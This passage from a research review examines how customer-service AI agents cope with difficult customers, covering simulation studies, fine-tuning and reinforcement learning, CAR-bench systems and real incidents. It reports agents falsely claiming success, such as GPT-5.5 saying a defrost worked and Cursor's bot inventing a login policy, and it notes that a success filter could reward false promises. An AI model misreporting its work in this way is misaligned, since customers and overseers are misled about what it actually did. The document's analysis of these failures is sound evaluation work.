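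Poor service from an agent can frustrate paid participants. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), 897 people shopped for clothes with either a helpful assistant or one designed to misunderstand them and dwell on trivia. Reported frustration rose from 0.06 with the helpful assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. This supports one feature of the scripted impatient user, whose outbursts follow the agent's failures. But most people stayed fairly calm even with the bad assistant. The assistants also only recommended products, so the study did not measure how often agents complete bookings.

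It is also uncertain whether a customer's temperament matters as much with people as in simulation. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, compared 2,000 simulated conversations with those of 290 participants. In some, a job candidate negotiated salary with an AI recruiter, and in others the AI had a reason to conceal something. The candidate's personality had the strongest effects in the simulated negotiations, but with people the AI's characteristics mattered more, especially whether it displayed its reasoning.

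If this holds for customer service, simulations with personality profiles exaggerate the effect of temperament. But 265 of the 290 participants rated themselves as agreeable, leaving only 25 disagreeable people across five scenarios, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of bad temper. The agents in the study also didn't call any tools.

Real customers can lose interest and leave, which role-players seldom do. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of the conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. The model imitated eventual buyers well, but its non-buyers asked about the price at points where real ones said they were busy. Among non-buyers, 25.1 percent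 of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones.

Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient hardly narrowed this difference between buyers and non-buyers, because it made the buyers too reluctant. Selling differs from changing a booking, where the customer usually needs the result. But a customer who gives up halfway through a booking also leaves the task unfinished, and a simulated user who keeps talking until the step limit gives the agent far more chances to recover than that customer would.

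## Attempts to make agents more robust

A company whose agent handles difficult customers badly can train the model on conversations with such customers or change only the software around it. Researchers tried both in 2025 and 2026, mostly with simulated customers.

### Training on cooperative customers only

Companies often fine-tune a small model on their own tasks because it costs less to run than a large one. Shim and colleagues imitated this with the MultiWOZ booking tasks. GPT-4.1-mini served cooperative simulated customers, and the researchers kept 1,308 conversations in which it made the right bookings. They turned each step the agent took into a separate training example, in which a model is given the conversation up to that point and learns to produce the next step. They used the resulting 25,511 examples to train three small models, Llama-3.2-3b, Qwen2.5-3b and Qwen2.5-7b.

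Before training, these models mostly completed fewer than 4 percent of the tasks. Afterwards, all three succeeded with more than 90 percent of cooperative customers, about as often as GPT-4.1-mini. They did worse with difficult customers, especially those who asked for something unavailable. Qwen2.5-3b succeeded in only 61.2 percent of those conversations, compared with 89.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

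Shim and colleagues also counted two kinds of error per conversation, repeated lookups of tool documentation and invented parameter names. The last row gives GPT-4.1-mini's counts for comparison:

| Model | Repeated lookups, cooperative | Repeated lookups, unavailable requests | Invented parameters, cooperative | Invented parameters, incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3b, fine-tuned | 0.05 | 1.46 | 0.48 | 1.33 |
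| Qwen2.5-3b, fine-tuned | 0.07 | 1.86 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7b, fine-tuned | 0.02 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 1.05 |

The small models looked up the same pages two to three times as often as GPT-4.1-mini when a customer asked for something unavailable. A likely reason is that every request in their training conversations had a matching tool, so those conversations included no examples of a search that correctly ended without finding one.

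According to the paper, fine-tuned models repeat lookups and invent parameters more often than models without this training. For repeated lookups, this is true against four of the five larger models in the main experiment. For invented parameters, it is mostly wrong. With incomplete messages, the five larger models invented between 1.05 and 6.44 parameters per conversation, and two of the three fine-tuned models invented fewer than any of those five. The comparison is also between different models, so it can't show what the fine-tuning changed.

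### Adding difficult customers to the training set

Shim and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3b on two other sets of 1,308 conversations. In the evenly mixed set, 40 percent of the conversations were with cooperative customers and 15 percent with each of the four difficult types. The reweighted set kept the 40 percent but had 30 percent incomplete messages and 10 percent of each other type. These are the success rates in percent:

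| Training set | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Off-task talk | Impatient | Incomplete messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Evenly mixed | 93.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 78.4 | 86.9 |
| Reweighted | 91.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

All three sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the kind of conversation, not the amount of data. The mixed set contained only about 520 cooperative conversations, yet the model served cooperative customers at least as well as before.

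Three-fifths of the average gain comes from unavailable requests. The other gains are too small to be certain. The gain for impatient users was 4.5 points, but the margin of error is about five points if each rate is based on 356 runs, as in the main experiment. The gains for off-task talk and incomplete messages are also within their margins of error. On incomplete messages, the reweighted set did clearly better than the cooperative set, but its lead over the evenly mixed set could be due to chance.

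The model handled unavailable requests as well with about 130 examples of them as with about 200, so a company may need only a modest number of such conversations to fix its agent's worst weakness. Shim and colleagues suggest an even mix of customer types by default, with a larger share for the types that matter most to the company.

The researchers kept a training conversation if the final database was correct, so they would have kept one in which GPT-4.1-mini booked the train but falsely promised a window seat. A small model trained on that conversation could learn to make the same false promise.

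### Did the model just get used to the simulator?

The same program simulated the customers in both training and testing, so Qwen2.5-3b may have learned how this simulated customer behaves. For example, the simulated customer will often accept a short refusal of an extra request, whereas a real customer might argue.

Testing the agent with a different simulator would show whether it still copes when customers write and react differently, but only a test with people would show whether the training helps real customers. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran both tests on a chat assistant without tools. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, with language-model judges giving the rewards. One copy practised with a language model instructed to play a user, and another with a simulator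 they had fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

The first two rows of the table give the judges' scores out of 100. The last row gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained copy to the original assistant, in a study with 283 participants:

| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with instructed simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
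| Instructed simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the instructed simulator gained 20 points when tested with that simulator and 12 with the fine-tuned one, but showed no measurable gain with people. Giving the instructed simulator varied personas, including an impatient one, produced a better assistant in automated tests, but it still did worse than the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

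This is a strong reason to doubt any gain measured only with the training simulator, though it may not fully apply to booking agents. The participants were getting help with writing, where quality is a matter of taste. In a separate automated test, the two copies did about equally well on mathematics and programming, where answers are either right or wrong, as bookings mostly are.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the study that evolved human-like personas for simulated customers, fine-tuned two tool-calling agents on successful airline and retail conversations. Both were copies of Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters). One trained only on conversations with the benchmark's ordinary simulated customer, and the other on a mixture of conversations with that customer and with the human-like ones. Both had the same amount of data and training.

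They then tested both copies with the impatient, sceptical, confused and incoherent customers from τ-Trait, whom neither copy had seen in training. The copy with the varied training succeeded 17 percent more often on retail tasks and 8 percent more often on airline and retail tasks combined, so some of the benefit carries over to another simulator.

Next, 36 people held 239 conversations with the two copies. The success rate was 29.5 percent for the copy with the ordinary training and 36.4 percent for the other, and the share of conversations with unwanted actions fell from 18.6 to 10.2 percent. If each copy handled half of the conversations, the margin of error for the difference in success is about 12 points, so the seven-point gain is encouraging but far from certain. The paper also reports that the training doubled the odds of success, but that figure is adjusted for the task, and the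 raw odds rose by only 37 percent. The participants were ordinary people following hints on a screen, so the study doesn't show how either copy would deal with angry customers.

### Customers who can walk out

Singh and colleagues used simulated customers' impatience to choose training data. The customers can leave if the agent keeps asking unnecessary questions or makes too little progress, and the conversation then counts as a failure even if the agent might have finished the task. Only successful conversations go into the training set. This filter favours those in which the agent looks things up instead of asking the customer.

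They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,958 such conversations. With GLM-5.2 playing emotional customers, its success rate rose from 37.6 to 54.7 percent. It also improved with a different customer model and on tasks from τ-bench and τ-Trait. When they trained it on only four of their ten domains, its success rate in the other six rose from 16.5 to 20.7 percent.

These results show that the training works, but not whether the emotional customers caused the improvement. Singh and colleagues compare their models with untrained models and models trained with other methods, but not with a copy trained on the same tasks with calm customers. EnvScaler, a method that generates artificial practice environments, reached 20.8 percent in the same six domains, although it used six times as many training conversations.

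### Reinforcement learning with customers who leave things out

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every User Says It All* that practice with difficult customers did not help agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from its own attempts.

They took a cooperative simulated customer and gave each sentence of its replies up to a 40 percent chance of being replaced with the word "inaudible". The simulator couldn't see which sentences the agent had missed. Unlike telling a simulator to be vague, this removes information without changing the customer's goal or manner.

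The standard training method they used, GRPO, lets the agent attempt the same task several times. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, and the attempts have mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, its credit is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Every step in an attempt gets the same credit. If the agent sensibly asks for a missing date but later books the wrong train, training discourages both the question and the booking.

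The researchers' own method, STAGPO, gives separate credit to individual steps. Before each step, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is still missing and what its latest tool calls returned. The program then finds steps the agent took in the same situation in other attempts. Suppose the date is missing in several attempts. If the agent usually succeeds after asking for it and usually fails after repeating the search, asking earns extra credit.

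These are the success rates in percent for Qwen3.5-4B on ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction tasks:

| Training | Tested with clear customers | Tested with 40% of sentences missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| GRPO, clear customers | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| GRPO, sentences missing | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| STAGPO, clear customers | 88.1 | 80.8 |
| STAGPO, sentences missing | 87.1 | 81.5 |

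With either method, the kind of customer the agent had practised with made almost no difference. The improvement came from STAGPO itself. On retail tasks from τ²-bench, practising with missing sentences under GRPO was no better than practising with clear customers (39.2 percent against 41.2). A smaller model did benefit from practising with missing sentences under STAGPO, scoring 76.8 percent on ToolWOZ instead of 72.9. But three GRPO runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points, and most figures in the table come from single runs.

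Telling the agent to ask more questions didn't help. One instruction made it ask five times as often after a gap, but its success score changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent couldn't tell which requirement was still open. They also saw trained agents act without first asking the customer to confirm, which doesn't lower the success score.

These customers never get angry or ask for the impossible, so the results apply only to missing information. The results don't contradict the gain Shim and colleagues found for incomplete messages. Shim and colleagues' small model learned by imitating conversations in which a better agent had already coped with such customers, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning can only build on its own successes.

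### Written lessons and program code

Training takes time, and a company that rents a model from a provider may not be able to train it. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor is one way to improve an agent without training. Two further systems came from a 2026 competition on CAR-bench, the in-car benchmark in which some tasks lack a tool, a parameter or a result.

*TRACE*, by researchers at Xiaomi and two Chinese universities, gives the agent short written lessons, called skills. Each skill covers one kind of operation, such as defrosting the windows, and has a one-line description. At every turn, the agent reads the descriptions, picks the relevant skills and adds their full text to its context. Between rounds of testing, another model compares successful and failed conversations that used the same skill, then rewrites the skill. The new version must not include memorised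 answers or details of particular tasks.

In one task, a driver asks the assistant to close the windows and turn on the front defrost. The policy requires the fan to run at level 2 or higher, but the tool for setting the fan is missing. GPT-5.5 on its own turned on the defrost without setting the fan and reported success. With the skills, it closed the windows and explained that it couldn't turn on the defrost because it had no control over the fan.

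Without the skills, GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on 73.5 percent of the tasks with something missing. With them, the figure was about 94 or 95 percent, judging by the averages in the paper. However, the researchers had refined the skills on the same public tasks.

*Policy as Code*, by Ivan Matveev, moves the rules out of the instructions and into a program. The model writes short Python programs that call the car's tools through Matveev's code. If high beams are forbidden while the fog lights are on, the code blocks the call. It can also check beforehand whether a tool exists in the task. If a tool returns "unknown", the code replaces the word with a marker that halts the program as soon as it tries to use the value, and the agent then has to report that the information is missing. The code also records failed actions so that the agent can't report them as successes.

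With this code, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b succeeded in all three attempts on 96.0 percent of the public tasks with something missing. Matveev gives no score for these tasks without the code. The CAR-bench paper had reported 37 percent for the same model, though not on exactly the same tasks.

The competition's organisers also ran both systems on 30 hidden tasks of all types, which neither developer had seen. Success means three successful attempts out of three:

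| System and model | Success without it | Success with it | Cost per attempt without it | Cost per attempt with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 70.0% | $0.17 | $0.27 |
| Policy as Code, gpt-oss-120b | 13.3% | 60.0% | $0.053 | $0.041 |

Both systems did much worse here than on the public tasks. Matveev attributes this to harder tasks, but both developers had also spent weeks or many rounds improving their systems on the public ones. With only 30 tasks, *TRACE*'s gain could partly be luck, but *Policy as Code*'s gain is too large for that. The code made the agent more reliable and also cheaper, because one program can make several tool calls before the model has to run again. It also raised a cheap open model to 60.0 percent, matching GPT-5.5 with the same code.

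Rules in code work only for problems a program can detect. Checks like Matveev's would miss a false promise of a window seat, because the booking call is valid and its result is known. The model still has to detect that the request goes beyond what the tool can do.

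## Evidence from deployed customer-service systems

Customer-service chatbots have made empty promises to real customers, one of whom took the company to a tribunal. The three best-known failures of these chatbots all became public because a customer sued or posted about them. It is unclear from the published accounts whether any of the three could call tools. Records of ordinary service chats cover a broader range of cases, but they seldom show whether customers got what they needed.

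### Air Canada, DPD and Cursor

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused to give him the lower rate.

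In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents, employees or chatbot told customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. He ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

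The case provides little evidence about difficult customers, because Moffatt asked a reasonable question that needed no tool. It may not involve a language model either. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the bot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bot could have been an older, scripted one that repeated a mistake an employee had written into it. But the case shows that a wrong answer can cost a company money even when no record in its database is wrong.

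In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp asked the chatbot of the delivery company DPD about a missing parcel. He said it couldn't tell him anything about the parcel, pass him on to a human or give him the call centre's number, according to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*. If so, the bot either had no working tools for these tasks or failed to use them.

Fortune (2024) reported that Beauchamp then asked the bot for a joke, and that the conversation ended with it swearing and calling DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. At his request, it also wrote a poem about a chatbot named DPD "who was useless at providing help" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). DPD switched off the AI function, but Beauchamp still didn't have his parcel. According to TechInformed, the company blamed an error after a system update and said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years.

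Shim and colleagues tested unavailable services, impatience and off-task talk mostly as separate conditions, whereas Beauchamp's exchange with DPD's bot went through all three in order. He went off-task only after the bot had failed to help him, so his off-task requests can't have caused that failure, though they did make it famous. In the scripted simulations, an agent that answers small talk receives fewer complaints, but DPD's bot would have done less damage if it had declined to write the poem.

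The third case began in April 2025, when users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, were logged out whenever they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that when they asked customer support why, an emailed reply from "Sam" said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell corrected the reply on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug. By then, some users had reported cancelling their subscriptions.

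None of the accounts mentions whether Sam could look up an account or a list of known faults. If it couldn't, the right answer was that it didn't know. Customers believed Sam's email, which eWeek quotes, because it presented the one-device limit as "a core security feature", a plausible thing for a software company to have.

Such incidents can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many conversations went well. Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, handles up to a million service chats on its busiest days. If one in 10,000 went as badly as Beauchamp's, that would be 100 in a day, and newspapers would report hardly any of them. Collections of incidents don't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, its entry on the Cursor case, says that the invented policy "reportedly" led to cancellations but gives no number.

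### Angry customers and human-like chatbots

Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, examined whether the common practice of giving chatbots a name and a face helps with angry customers. They obtained 461,689 chatbot sessions, recorded in 2016 and 2017, from a mobile-phone company in one European country. The bot had a name, a cartoon portrait and a page about its likes and dislikes. It handled subjects such as invoices and SIM card activation, but the paper doesn't say whether it could change anything in a customer's account.

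The researchers measured anger by the share of a customer's words that are listed under anger in a standard dictionary. They measured how human the bot seemed by counting how often the customer used its name. Using the name more often was associated with lower satisfaction ratings, but only among customers who showed anger.

This result is fragile. Customers rated only 7.5 percent of the sessions and used the name about three times per hundred sessions, and the effect barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper also reports an effect at an impossible level of anger, one standard deviation below the mean. The mean share of angry words was 0.06 and the standard deviation was 1.7, so the share at that level would be negative.

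The experiments are more convincing. In one, 197 online participants imagined that they had received a broken camera shortly before a trip. Half of them read a version meant to make them angry, with a late delivery and a long wait on hold. All of them then went through a scripted chat with either a plain bot called "the Automated Customer Service Center" or a bot called "Jamie", which had a portrait and wrote in the first person. Angry participants gave the plain bot 2.58 stars out of five and Jamie 2.09. Calm participants gave them 3.16 and 3.44, a difference that could be due to chance.

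Crolic and colleagues attribute the lower rating to disappointed expectations, since angry people punish disappointment more. In a later experiment, participants expected more of Jamie than of the plain bot before the chat but judged the two equally capable afterwards. Two other results fit this explanation. The human-like bot did no harm when it solved the problem, and the effect disappeared when the bot warned people not to expect too much. The explanation is specific to anger, since participants who read a sad story preferred Jamie.

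The bots in the experiments followed a fixed script and called no tools, so the experiments measured satisfaction, not whether a booking gets made. Averaged over the two bots, angry participants rated the same chat about one star lower than calm ones did. In company data, a low rating from an angry customer is therefore weak evidence that the agent served that customer worse.

### How often customers are frustrated or ask for too much

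Three sets of real conversations give rates, each with its own definition:

| Conversations | What the researchers or the company counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, chats handled by AI, 2024 | Requests that an algorithm flagged as beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% |
| Alibaba, the same chats | Frustration or doubts that an algorithm detected | 8.6% |
| Appointment booking and call routing | Frustration that human annotators recognised | about 33% |
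| WildChat, a general chatbot | Any departure from ideal behaviour, judged by GPT-5.4 | 22.6% |

The Alibaba figures come from the field experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Of the systems in this section, Alibaba's is the closest to a tool-calling agent. Its language model used the customer's order information, asked follow-up questions and carried out predefined procedures, although the paper doesn't list its tools. Human workers supervised it and could take over at any time.

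The 44.1 percent overstates the share of customers who asked for the impossible, because it includes people who changed their request midway and many requests that Alibaba's staff could handle even though the AI couldn't. But Alibaba had picked these chats as suitable for the AI. They covered only standard problems and made up about 6 percent of all chats, yet requests went beyond the AI's ability in almost half of them.

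An agent should be more cautious when impossible requests are this common. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of requests were impossible, an agent that seldom refused made fewer errors than a more cautious one. If 44.1 percent were impossible, the agent that seldom refused would make errors in about 23 percent of conversations, compared with about 8 percent for the more cautious one.

The 8.6 percent figure for frustration is probably too low. Each chat falls into only one category, so a customer who would have lost her temper if she hadn't been handed over early isn't counted. Supervisors took over another 12.3 percent of the chats, often because they noticed early signs of frustration.

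The much higher figure of about 33 percent comes from a broader definition of frustration and from parts of the conversation where trouble was likely. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) studied 555 conversations from one week of a deployed system that books appointments and routes calls. The system could act on requests, but the paper doesn't specify whether a language model ran it. The annotators also counted users who showed frustration without angry words, for example by repeating a request that the system had failed to meet. They agreed only moderately with one another. The paper doesn't report the share of frustrated users, so the 33 percent is inferred from a classifier that labelled every conversation as calm and was right 67 percent of the time.

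These users rarely sounded like the scripted impatient customer. The company's own detector, which searched for swear words, insults and expressions of negative emotion, found only 1 percent of the frustrated conversations. The average message was about three words long. Frustration mostly came from the task itself, such as when the system kept offering appointment times the user had already ruled out. Crolic and colleagues also measured anger by counting words, so they probably missed most of the frustrated customers in their data. They cite an older estimate that up to 20 percent of calls to human call centres involve hostile or angry customers.

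None of these studies gives a rate for customers who leave the subject. The closest category is Yang and colleagues' "goal switching", in which the user brings up unrelated side goals. They report that it appears mainly late in long conversations, as impatience does, but don't say how often. Their 22.6 percent also comes from people talking to older models, since WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which gives those dates, left out conversations in which the chatbot refused immediately. This is a common way to clean such data, but it could also remove some requests for unavailable services.

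### Does frustration cause failure or follow from it?

Conversation logs seldom record whether the task succeeded. Alibaba's researchers used two substitutes, the customer's rating and whether she contacted the company again about the same problem within a week. They compared each chat that the AI had started with a similar one that a human worker had handled alone:

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Difference in rating (1 to 5) | Difference in repeat contacts (points) |
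|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm handed over a request beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | −0.01 | +0.4 |
| Algorithm handed over a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 |
| Supervisor took over | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 |
| AI finished the chat alone | 35.0% | −0.86 | −0.6 |

When the AI finished a chat alone, customers rated the service almost a point lower than they rated human workers, but they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The researchers suspect that customers disliked how the AI communicated. Neither measure can replace checking the records, because customers who give up don't come back either. Across the whole experiment, customers rated only 17 percent of chats.

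The gap in the second row comes partly from selecting the AI's bad conversations. The row includes only AI chats in which the customer had already become frustrated with the AI, while the human chats used for comparison were similar only at the start and may have gone smoothly. The fairest comparison covers all the standard chats, because workers were randomly assigned to have the AI or not. It shows a drop of 0.41 points in ratings and no clear change in repeat contacts, but it measures the effect of using the AI, not the effect of customer frustration.

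In the same data, most of the frustration seems to have arisen during the chat. A language model scored the mood of each customer's first message from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative). Customers whom the algorithm later flagged as frustrated averaged 1.73, only slightly above those whose chats the AI finished alone (1.66) and below those who asked for something it couldn't do (1.84). This supports the scripted simulator's assumption that outbursts follow failure and delay, and counts against simulations in which the customer is bad-tempered from the start.

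It also means that a company can't measure the effect of anger by comparing its angry customers with its calm ones, because many of the angry ones are angry about a failure that has already happened. A better test would compare customers who were angry in their first message with calm customers who had the same problem, and use the company's records to check whether each problem was solved. Alibaba's researchers had scores for 27,469 first messages but used them only to match similar chats.
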